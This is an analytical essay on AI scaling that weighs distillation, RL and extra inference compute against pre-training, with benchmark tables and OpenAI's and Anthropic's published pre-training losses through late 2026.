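Distillation is the most direct way to give a model suitable content, because it trains the model on a stronger model's answers. The best-known comparison with RL comes from the 2025 paper that introduced DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The researchers trained two copies of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. One copy was trained with RL alone for more than 10,000 steps. The other was trained only with supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of which were reasoning examples produced during R1's training.

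| Test | Qwen2.5-32B with RL | Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | DeepSeek-R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME. Contamination can't easily explain the difference, because both versions came from the same base model and would have memorised the same problems. The result reflects DeepSeek's methods at the time, so better RL might have narrowed the gap.

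A small model trained on good data, such as R1's solutions, still depends indirectly on a large pre-training run. R1 could write those solutions only because DeepSeek had already pre-trained a very strong base model and applied RL to it. That base model has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

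The 32-billion-parameter student is a poor example of reducing pre-training compute, because its own pre-training on 18 trillion tokens took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than its teacher's. It benefited instead from the teacher's RL and from whatever DeepSeek had gained through a better design and many more total parameters.

DeepSeek also distilled R1 into the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, which had about a quarter of the teacher's pre-training compute. The distilled model scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, higher than the 32-billion-parameter model scored after its own RL. This smaller student shows more clearly how much compute distillation saves, because DeepSeek had already used most of the compute needed for a strong reasoning model to train R1.

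DeepSeek now uses distillation for a different purpose, to combine several expert models into one. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek (2026) first trained a separate expert for each area, such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each expert started from the base model and went through supervised fine-tuning and then RL. A single model then learned from the experts through on-policy distillation.

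In this method, the student writes its own answer, and training compares its probabilities for each next token with the expert's. The cost at each position is the reverse KL divergence:

cost = sum over tokens of (student's probability × log(student's probability / expert's probability))

If the student gives two tokens 50% each and the expert gives them 90% and 10%, the loss is 0.51, and it falls to zero when the two agree. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas in RL with checkable answers it may get only one reward for thousands of tokens. Because the student is trained on its own answers, it also learns how to continue from partial answers it would produce itself.

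These experts don't replace a large pre-training run, because they are themselves products of one. Even after showing how well distillation works, DeepSeek chose to pre-train the larger V4 model with nearly three times the compute behind R1's base model. The run used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on 33 trillion tokens and 49 billion active parameters.

### Own compute, data and borrowed compute

Producing better data also often takes someone else's compute. Wang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama rewrite the web pages for their main collection, which came to 73.8 billion tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this took about 1.0 × 10²² FLOP. Midtraining the 3-billion-parameter model on 220 billion tokens took about 4 × 10²¹. Preparing the text therefore used more than twice as much compute as training on it, excluding the compute used to pre-train the 70-billion-parameter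 model and to generate the DeepSeek reasoning in the final mixture. Other developers can reuse the collection without spending that compute again, but a count of the small model's own training compute leaves out the compute used to produce its data.

Gandhi and colleagues' work is harder to classify because both of their sets of examples relied on stronger models. Claude wrote the first set, and a larger Qwen model rewrote the second. But the version of the second set without the useful habits went through the same rewriting and still failed, so at least in that comparison, the content mattered separately from the compute used to prepare it.

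No experiment has measured how much of the dependence comes from the amount of pre-training and how much from its content, and the balance probably changes as pre-training increases. The compute used to pre-train the model itself seems to matter most early on, when the model is still acquiring the basic skills that later training will use. The Llama models that caught up with Qwen had already been trained on 9 trillion tokens, so they don't show that good data can make up for too little pre-training. Once a model has those basic skills, the content of its training text largely determines whether RL can make use of them, and moderate differences in compute are a weak predictor of which of two models will gain more.

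Borrowed compute can supply much of the rest for anyone with access to a stronger model. It reduces the compute a follower needs, but not the total compute needed to reach that level of ability for the first time. As with Orca, it can't improve the strongest model, whose developer needs more pre-training, more RL or new data.

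## Can more inference compute replace pre-training?

Distillation lets a small model benefit from the compute used to train a larger one. Another option is to keep the small model unchanged and use more compute on each question, by having it reason for longer, revise its answers or try many times. If it can match a much larger model this way, the developer could have used less compute for pre-training.

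As with RLHF, pre-training hasn't necessarily become less valuable when a small model catches up with a larger one by using more inference compute. The larger model might gain even more from the extra compute, in which case pre-training and inference would be complements.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was the first careful comparison of extra inference and extra pre-training at equal total compute. The researchers used a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the small model and tested it on 500 competition problems from MATH. They chose mathematics because they expected extra inference to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is reasoning from it.

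The model used the extra compute in two ways. In search, it wrote many solutions or many versions of each step, and a second model, the verifier, scored them and kept the best. In revision, the model tried to improve on its earlier attempts, which the researchers had fine-tuned it to do. Revision also needed a way to choose among the attempts, because revising turned about 38% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones.

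The best method depended on the difficulty of the question. Snell and colleagues measured difficulty by how many of 2,048 attempts the model got right, and sorted the questions into five equal groups. Repeatedly revising one answer worked best on easy questions, while a mixture of revisions and fresh starts worked best on harder ones. Intensive search worsened results on easy questions, apparently because it found solutions that the verifier overrated. With the search method matched to the difficulty, 16 attempts did about as well as generating 64 attempts and having the verifier pick the best.

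They then compared this small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. Both had the same amount of training text. For a fair comparison, the small model should be allowed to spend whatever compute the large one would have used in training and in answering. The two formulas for compute give the size of this allowance. If the small model has N parameters and gives one answer per question, its compute is:

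pre-training: X = 6 × N × D_pretrain

inference: Y = 2 × N × D_inference

D_pretrain is the number of training tokens, and D_inference is the number of tokens it generates over its lifetime. A model M times larger multiplies both amounts by M, for a total of M × (X + Y). If the small model uses k times its normal inference, its total is X + k × Y. The two totals are equal when:

k = M + (M − 1) × X/Y

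Since X/Y is 3 × D_pretrain/D_inference, this becomes:

k = M + 3 × (D_pretrain/D_inference) × (M − 1)

For M = 14, k is 14 + 39 × (D_pretrain/D_inference), so the allowance depends heavily on how much people will use the model:

| Generated tokens per training token | Inference the small model can use |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 404 times as much |
| 1 | 53 times as much |
| 10 | 18 times as much |

The formula includes a factor of 14 because each token takes one-fourteenth as much compute on the small model as on the large one. The rest of the formula is the saving in training compute, spread over all the answers the small model will give. The compute available for each answer is therefore very large if the model answers only a few questions, and falls to little more than 14 times the normal inference compute if it is heavily used.

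Snell and colleagues tested ratios of 0.16, 0.79 and 22 generated tokens per training token, which allow the small model about 258, 63 and 16 times the inference compute. With light use, the small model generally won on easy and medium questions, and sometimes on the second-hardest group. With heavy use, it still won on easy questions but lost on harder ones. On the hardest fifth of questions, extra inference helped very little, and more pre-training worked better.

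An invented example shows why both difficulty and usage matter. Suppose the larger model solves a problem 30% of the time in one attempt, and the small model can always tell whether an answer is correct. The table shows how many attempts the small model needs for the same 30% chance, and whether they fit within its compute budget.

| Small model's success rate per attempt | Attempts needed | Light use (258 allowed) | Moderate use (63 allowed) | Heavy use (16 allowed) |
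|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.1% | 357 | No | No | No |

Several features of the experiment favoured the small model. The larger model got no extra inference compute, although a developer could have given it some. Sorting the questions took 2,048 attempts per question, eight times the largest search budget, and the researchers left this compute out of the comparison. They also sorted the questions using the known answers, which nobody has in normal use.

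The larger model also used 14 times the training compute inefficiently, because all of the increase went into parameters. A compute-optimal developer would increase the parameters and the text by about 3.7 times each, so each token would take only 3.7 times as much compute to generate. With ten generated tokens per training token, the small model could then use about 8 times its normal inference compute within the same total budget, instead of 18 times. A developer could also design the small model for repeated sampling from the start. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that this means overtraining it heavily, though the paper tested only models with fewer than 1 billion parameters.

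However, the methods were primitive by current standards. Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune their model to make it revise its answers usefully, whereas developers now use RL to train models to reason at length. Better methods might let a small model do more with the same compute, but they would probably help the larger model too.

### How much inference replaces a tenfold increase in training?

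In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared several techniques for the research organisation Epoch AI. They expected that, for most language tasks, a developer could cut training compute by about one order of magnitude by using one to two orders of magnitude more compute per answer. This rule of thumb excludes tasks that need specific facts or very particular skills, such as knowing which words rhyme.

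The exchange rate depends on how easily someone can check an answer. The main evidence comes from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs to solve competition problems:

| What the system can do with its programs | Largest saving in training compute | Extra inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Submit only ten of them | 10 times | 28 times |
| Test every one | 1,000 times | 1 million times |

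Each new program is another chance to succeed if the system can test them all. If it can submit only ten, it has to select them first, and writing more programs eventually stops improving the selection. Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in the larger figure because they extrapolated far beyond their data. In mathematics, the Minerva model's performance stopped improving after a certain number of samples, even when one correct sample counted as success.

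The room for this trade-off can also shrink as performance approaches its maximum. In the board game Hex, programs that combined a neural network with search through possible moves could exchange training compute for search compute over a wide range. But a larger network couldn't reach perfect play without more search, and at perfect play only one combination of training and search minimized both types of compute.

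Extra inference can cancel out a tenfold saving in training compute. If the smaller model needs ten times as much inference compute per answer, it saves compute overall only if the larger model would have used less than a tenth of its training compute on answers. If it needs a hundred times as much, the limit is about 1%. The trade therefore suits a model that answers a few valuable questions, such as a research system inside a company, much better than it suits a public chatbot.

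### What the scores of released models show

Both studies predate today's reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for the same trade-off in more recent public scores, partly to see whether extra inference could undermine legal limits on training compute. He grouped models by estimated training compute and by the number of tokens they generated on each of four tests, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

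Scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off in every release period examined. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Over time, scores have generally peaked at higher token counts, so newer models seem able to use longer reasoning, but there is no sign that the gains continue indefinitely.

The levelling off is weaker evidence than it looks, because each point on the curve comes from different models. The curve could level off because the models that write the most aren't the best ones, rather than because any particular model stops improving when it writes more. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling. However, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly finds that more inference compute doesn't keep raising Elo ratings, which score models by how often they beat one another.

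Ruiloba Portilla estimates how much inference compute it takes to replace training compute, using GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. He concludes that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

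This figure needs two corrections. First, 1.6 million is about 14.4 times 111,300, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude, not 1.4. Second, it compares tokens rather than compute, and a token usually takes less compute on a smaller model. If the developers split the extra training compute evenly between model size and text, the larger models have about 3.2 times as many parameters. The smaller ones then use about 14.4 / 3.2 = 4.5 times as much inference compute, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

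That estimate depends on an assumption about model size that may be wrong. The factor would be 14 if the two groups of models were equally large and differed only in training text, but about 1.4 if they differed only in size. So we can't tell from the token counts whether the exchange rate falls within the range of 10 to 100 that Villalobos and Atkinson proposed.

A bigger problem is that the comparison wasn't controlled. The groups mix models from different release dates, so a recent model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP may reach 70% because of better RL or distillation from a stronger model. Post-training would then be replacing some of the pre-training that inference compute appears to replace. The training compute of most closed models is also an estimate. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges this last problem and says that scarce data are the main limitation.

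### Two models released together

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b are easier to compare because they came out on the same day and users can set how much each one reasons. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute and scored higher on every benchmark Ruiloba Portilla compared, at every token budget.

The benefit of extra reasoning varied widely by benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each tenfold increase in tokens raised the larger model's score by about five times as many points as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, where a model deals with simulated customers, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to gain more than the smaller one on harder benchmarks, though the pattern didn't follow difficulty exactly.

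The results suggest that inference and training are complements on hard tasks, because the better-trained model gains more from each extra token. Ruiloba Portilla instead describes inference as substituting best for training on these tasks. Substitution fits the easier benchmarks, where the smaller model can close some of the gap by reasoning for longer. The evidence for both patterns is thin, because he calculated each slope from only two settings, low and high effort.

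These two models also show how design can weaken the case for replacing a larger model with many attempts from a smaller one. Each uses only some of its parameters for each token, 3.6 billion for the smaller and 5.1 billion for the larger. A token therefore takes only about 1.4 times as much compute on the larger model, even though training it took nine times as much. In the matching formula, the small model's compute allowance under heavy use would fall towards 1.4 times its normal inference, leaving little for extra attempts. The equivalent figure in the PaLM 2 experiment was 14 times.

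### One model at different points in its training

The cleanest way to vary pre-training alone is to compare versions of one model from different points in its training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) did this with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The researchers gave each version school-level maths problems with reasoning that contained a deliberate mistake and led to a wrong answer. They then added the word "Wait," and let the model continue, to see whether it would notice and correct the mistake.

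They then set several targets for the number of correct answers and measured how much text each version needed to generate to reach them. They repeated the "Wait," prompt so that weaker versions could reach the same targets. The versions with more pre-training needed less inference compute for the same number of correct answers. The model's size never changed, so less text meant less compute, and the result avoids the uncertainty about model size in the public scores.

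The experiment supports the basic trade-off, but on a narrow task designed to reward reconsidering an answer. It doesn't show how much inference compute would replace a given amount of pre-training on ordinary questions. Essential AI also removed one version from the comparison as an outlier.

Another part of the study suggests why weaker models gain less from longer reasoning. Across OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, the logarithm of pre-training compute had a correlation of 0.84 with success at correcting mistakes that the researchers had planted. The correlation was only 0.32 when the models had to correct their own mistakes on similar problems, but 0.75 for how often they explicitly pointed out an error. More pre-training seems to make a model better at noticing mistakes well before it can reliably correct them.

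The second test was deliberately hard, since it included only questions that every version of a given size had failed. This left just 50 questions for the 32-billion-parameter model. The low correlation may therefore reflect those questions more than self-correction in general.

### Giving frontier models much larger budgets

Older and smaller models may also reach their limits sooner than today's best models. In the UK AI Security Institute study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave recent models far more tokens than most evaluations allow. They ran five tests on six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026, and also used results from two cybersecurity tests with an overlapping set of models.

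Each model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and when its working text grew too long, it could continue from a summary. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. The table shows the average gain from extending the usual budget. The last column converts this into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the token count.

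| Test | Usual token budget | Extended budget | Gain in points | Estimated gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
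| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the budget rose by only 37%, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the test may depend on knowledge the models lack, or that its grading may no longer detect improvements.

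The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems, so one extra solution adds more than 8 points. The study also counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model could not identify which one. On most tests, scores fell when the researchers counted only the first or last answer. Feedback helped especially on Humanity's Last Exam, where the extra tokens added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it.

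Newer models made better use of large amounts of inference compute. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off first, while later ones generally kept improving. The clearest example is a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model tested on it, soon stopped making progress, probably because it couldn't do the later steps. Three newer models were still making progress at 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the newest, also levelled off, but only after completing most of the steps.

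The relationship looks S-shaped. Extra inference helps little when a model can't make progress on a task, a lot when it can make some, and little again when it already nearly completes the task. This suggests that better models and more inference complement each other on hard tasks. But the study didn't vary pre-training, and the newer models may be better because of RL or better data, so the results are evidence about better models in general.

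The results differed when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten independent runs and checked whether at least one succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%, but newer models benefited less on all five tests. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Repeated attempts seem to compensate for a model's unreliability, while long runs help more when a model can keep building on its own work. Whether inference compute substitutes for a better model or complements it may therefore depend on how the model uses that compute.

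### Where substitution works and where it stops

The biggest difference between these cases may be how early a model can detect a mistake. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a small model gets each one right 50% of the time while a large model gets each one right 80% of the time. If they can check only the finished result, the small model succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts and the large one about once in nine, so the small model needs about 110 times as many attempts. If they can check each step and retry it until it is right, the small model needs an average of 20 step attempts and the large one 12.5, so the small model needs only 1.6 times as many.

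With checks at every step, a small model that needs one-fourteenth of the compute to run would easily beat the larger one. Without them, it could make enough attempts only if it were used very lightly. This would explain why inference compute substitutes so well for pre-training in programming with automatic tests or in formal mathematics. It also explains why the verifier was important in the PaLM 2 experiment, and why it stopped helping once search began to exploit its errors.

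Facts learned in pre-training are harder to replace with inference compute. A model can sometimes work out a missing step in a proof, but not an obscure date that was never in its training data. Guessing repeatedly helps only if there is a way to check the guesses. A tool such as a search engine could supply the date, but then the extra reasoning mainly helps the model find and use information from outside itself.

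Even on suitable tasks, extra inference can compensate for only a limited difference in pre-training. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that, among models that predict traffic movements, each size was the best choice only over a certain range of inference compute. Beyond that range, a larger model made better use of the same compute. Language models probably behave similarly, but the point at which a larger model becomes better will depend on the task, the method and model design.

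The best-supported conclusion is that extra inference can replace roughly one order of magnitude of pre-training compute when the smaller model sometimes solves the problem and can pick out a good answer. It could plausibly replace more where answers can be checked reliably with little compute, but the evidence for this relies on extrapolation. More pre-training is usually the better use of compute when the smaller model almost never solves the problem or has to serve a very large number of users.

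## What do frontier models since GPT-4 show?

The largest models are too expensive for controlled experiments like those of Shen and colleagues, so most evidence about them comes from the models developers have chosen to release. This evidence is hard to interpret because developers usually change pre-training, post-training and inference together between releases and publish few details. But in late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pre-training losses of their past models, which let us check some earlier guesses.

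### GPT-4.5 and ten times the pre-training

After releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI released only smaller models for nearly two years. GPT-4.5, a large model, came out on 27 February 2025 to a lukewarm reception. It did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that was 50 times cheaper, and within two months OpenAI announced plans to retire GPT-4.5. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts a 2024 report by The Information that OpenAI's next large model, then called Orion, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

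GPT-4.5 was much better than GPT-4 itself, though. Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?* reports scores of 31% for GPT-4 at its release and 69% for GPT-4.5 on GPQA Diamond, the test of difficult science questions. GPT-4o, which came out between them, scored 49%. Mark Chen of OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 did as well on benchmarks as the company had expected.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, Trevor Chow tested whether GPT-4.5 benefited from its extra pre-training, which he says used ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. He compared it with eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months in 2024. Training methods probably changed little in that time, so differences between the Llama models should mostly reflect pre-training compute. Chow fitted a trend of their benchmark scores against compute and extended it to GPT-4.5,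 which scored on or above the trend.

The calculation needs a figure for GPT-4, which Chow puts at about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He got there in three ways:

| Basis for the estimate | GPT-4's pre-training compute |
|---|---|
| Reported size and text (280 billion active parameters, 13 trillion tokens) | About 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Reported hardware (25,000 A100 chips for three months at 33% efficiency) | About 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
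| GPT-3's compute times 100, the usual step between generations | About 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

That puts GPT-4.5 at about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than six times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model, so Chow's prediction assumes that the trend holds well beyond the data. Chow got a very similar result by starting from GPT-4's own scores and adding the improvement expected from ten times the compute and two years of better methods. If methods make compute four times as effective each year, the two together are equivalent to 160 times the compute.

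The comparison is good evidence that pre-training still worked at this scale, but it doesn't show exactly how much pre-training contributed, because GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training than the Llama models. A reader of the essay objected that generations are very hard to compare without access to the base models, because post-training has become more effective and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks people care about.

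GPT-4.5 therefore disappointed mainly because other methods had improved models more for less money. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same week, cost only "tens of millions" of dollars to train and nearly matched GPT-4.5 even with reasoning turned off. Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI, concluded that pre-training wasn't the best use of compute in 2025, but would be again once the easy gains from reasoning had run out.

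### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes it as a system that decides when to answer quickly and when to think for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it was probably the first GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor. This estimate comes from outside OpenAI and covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks total development compute probably rose, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

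Epoch's explanation is that pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training, so tripling post-training took only about 1% as much additional compute as tripling pre-training. Around September 2024, the training methods behind reasoning models made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training, so any developer would then scale post-training first.

Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the newer methods, a developer could match it by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch calls the factor of ten a rough estimate based on limited data and says it varies by benchmark.

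This looks like substitution, but the estimate doesn't measure whether the new methods would have helped GPT-4.5 more or less than they helped a smaller model.

Epoch instead attributes OpenAI's choice to time and money. Reasoning training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and suitable problems, which take time to collect. OpenAI was under pressure to release soon because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and customers had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. It also lacked the chips for a much larger run. Epoch's Josh You estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Continuing the old trend to 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months.

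Post-training could deliver gains for little compute only for a limited time. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1 unit of compute and pre-training at 100, post-training would reach 100 units after eight months, and tripling it would then take as much compute as tripling pre-training. Epoch therefore expected developers to return to larger training runs, and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

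A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly suggests that the recent acceleration came from RL catching up with the scale of pre-training. If so, the speed-up would be a one-time effect that moved the longer-term trend forward by less than a year.

### How much of the gain comes from longer answers?

The philosopher Toby Ord is more sceptical about what RL achieved. He argues that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to write longer answers. Developers have to pay for those longer answers every time someone uses the model, but they pay for a pre-training run once.

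The usual charts can make it hard to see how much compute higher accuracy requires. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses two that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One plots accuracy on AIME, the mathematics competition, against training compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. Both show compute on a logarithmic axis. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute required, though it looks like steady progress. If ten times as many tokens raise accuracy from 40% to 60%, reaching 80% takes a hundred times as many as reaching 40%.

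Ord's view is plausible. Villalobos and Atkinson give a rule of thumb that 10 to 100 times as much inference compute per answer can substitute for ten times as much training compute. Reasoning models often write tens of times as many tokens as ordinary chat models, so longer answers could explain all of Epoch's tenfold saving, even if RL improved nothing else.

One way to test this is to look at models with their reasoning switched off, as Ord's critics do. Three consecutive Sonnet models from Anthropic are useful here because they had almost the same pre-training loss. Anthropic scores its models on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, its successor (usually called 3.6) scored 132.9, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5.

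Only the last of these could reason at length before answering. Longer answers can therefore explain at most 7.6 of the 10.5 points, or 72% of the gain, and at least 2.9 points came from something else. The real share is probably lower, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also improved without its reasoning. In that mode it came close to GPT-4.5 on other benchmarks, and GPT-4.5 scores 137 on this index. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have scored about 135 without reasoning, longer answers added 5.5 points, roughly half of the gain. The 135 is a guess, but it suggests that Ord is right that longer answers are important and may be wrong that they account for most of the improvement.

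The other main objection is that prices are falling. GPT-4.5 cost 50 times as much as o3-mini. If that is the price per token, o3-mini could write almost 50 times as many tokens per answer and still cost less. Longer answers are a recurring cost, but a small reasoning model may cost less to use than the large model it replaces.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues more broadly against Ord. One reader proposed checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of task they can complete. Some growth in cost is harmless, since a person also charges more for a longer job. Suppose models go from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks. If the cost per task rises from $1 to $8, an hour of work still costs the same. If it rises to $64, each hour costs eight times as much, and progress depends on spending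 more each time a model is used.

Neither side can fully separate the causes of recent gains using public data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But those models combined more RL with longer answers, and often with a new base model. Switching off reasoning removes the longer answers, but it doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of any change in pre-training.

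### OpenAI's loss curve

Pre-training loss can at least partly separate them, because developers measure it before RL. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures are for log-perplexity, another name for the loss defined earlier, measured on OpenAI's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the code as a fixed snapshot kept out of training.

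GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the loss curve as nearly flat from GPT-4 until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except for GPT-4.5. He attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

In the published numbers, the loss was nearly flat from GPT-4 to o3, falling by less than 0.01 in two years, compared with 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876, which supports Chow's conclusion that its extra pre-training worked.

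But pre-training can improve even when loss stays flat. Chow cites estimates that GPT-4o and similar models from 2024 were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4. If GPT-4o matched GPT-4's loss at a fraction of the size, OpenAI had become much better at pre-training and used the improvement to make its models cheaper. The curve shows how good each base model was, but not what it cost to train or run.

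The loss then fell quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, leaving out the unreleased model, for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.732. On average, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra gave it about 47%. (These are geometric averages, because loss averages logarithms.)

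The factor of seven partly reflects where the fall started. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the fall only returned OpenAI to the loss it had reached in February 2025. If we count only new records, loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by another 0.115 in the 21 months to GPT-6.2 Astra. The monthly rate of decline still increased, but by a factor of less than four.

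### Could the curve be an artefact?

Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small.

The main risk with a small set is that a small amount of one company's code doesn't represent text in general. Random error is probably less of a problem. Every model predicts the same text, so an unusually difficult file raises all their losses, and its effect largely cancels out when we compare them. Chance also seems unlikely to produce a fall of 0.14 across several successive models.

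OpenAI's models may have become better at predicting code in particular. Developers now want models that can program, and a base model trained on more code will have a lower loss on code even if it is no better at anything else. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions that developers are still working out, among other things, how much of the training text should be code. Pachocki concedes that loss on code is a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. The same problem could affect comparisons between newer models, though less severely.

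A change in tokenization may also distort the flat part of the curve. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new method uses fewer tokens for the same code, each token contains more information and is harder to predict. With 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.91 / 0.95 = 0.958, so GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement and GPT-4.5's 0.876 a large one.

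This possibility affects how we explain the later fall. At face value, GPT-4.5 reduced loss by 0.034 with ten times the compute and two years of research. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141, about four times as much. If both falls came from compute alone, at the same rate, the second would have required about 10,000 times the compute, which no developer could have managed in 19 months. With the 5% correction, GPT-4.5's improvement becomes 0.082, and the same calculation gives about 50 times the compute. So we can't infer from the curve alone how much of the fall came from larger training runs. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP, which would help answer this.

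OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI had already helped design its most recent models.

Some outside evidence also supports the measurement. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code with the same tokens and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Because another company reached a similar loss, OpenAI's low figures are less likely to come only from its models having seen related code. But Microsoft used the same small test, so its result doesn't show whether the finding extends to other text.

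### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic provides a more independent comparison because it uses different text. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's losses and argued that they miss the effects of RL. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, gives the figures from his charts:

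| Model | Date | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
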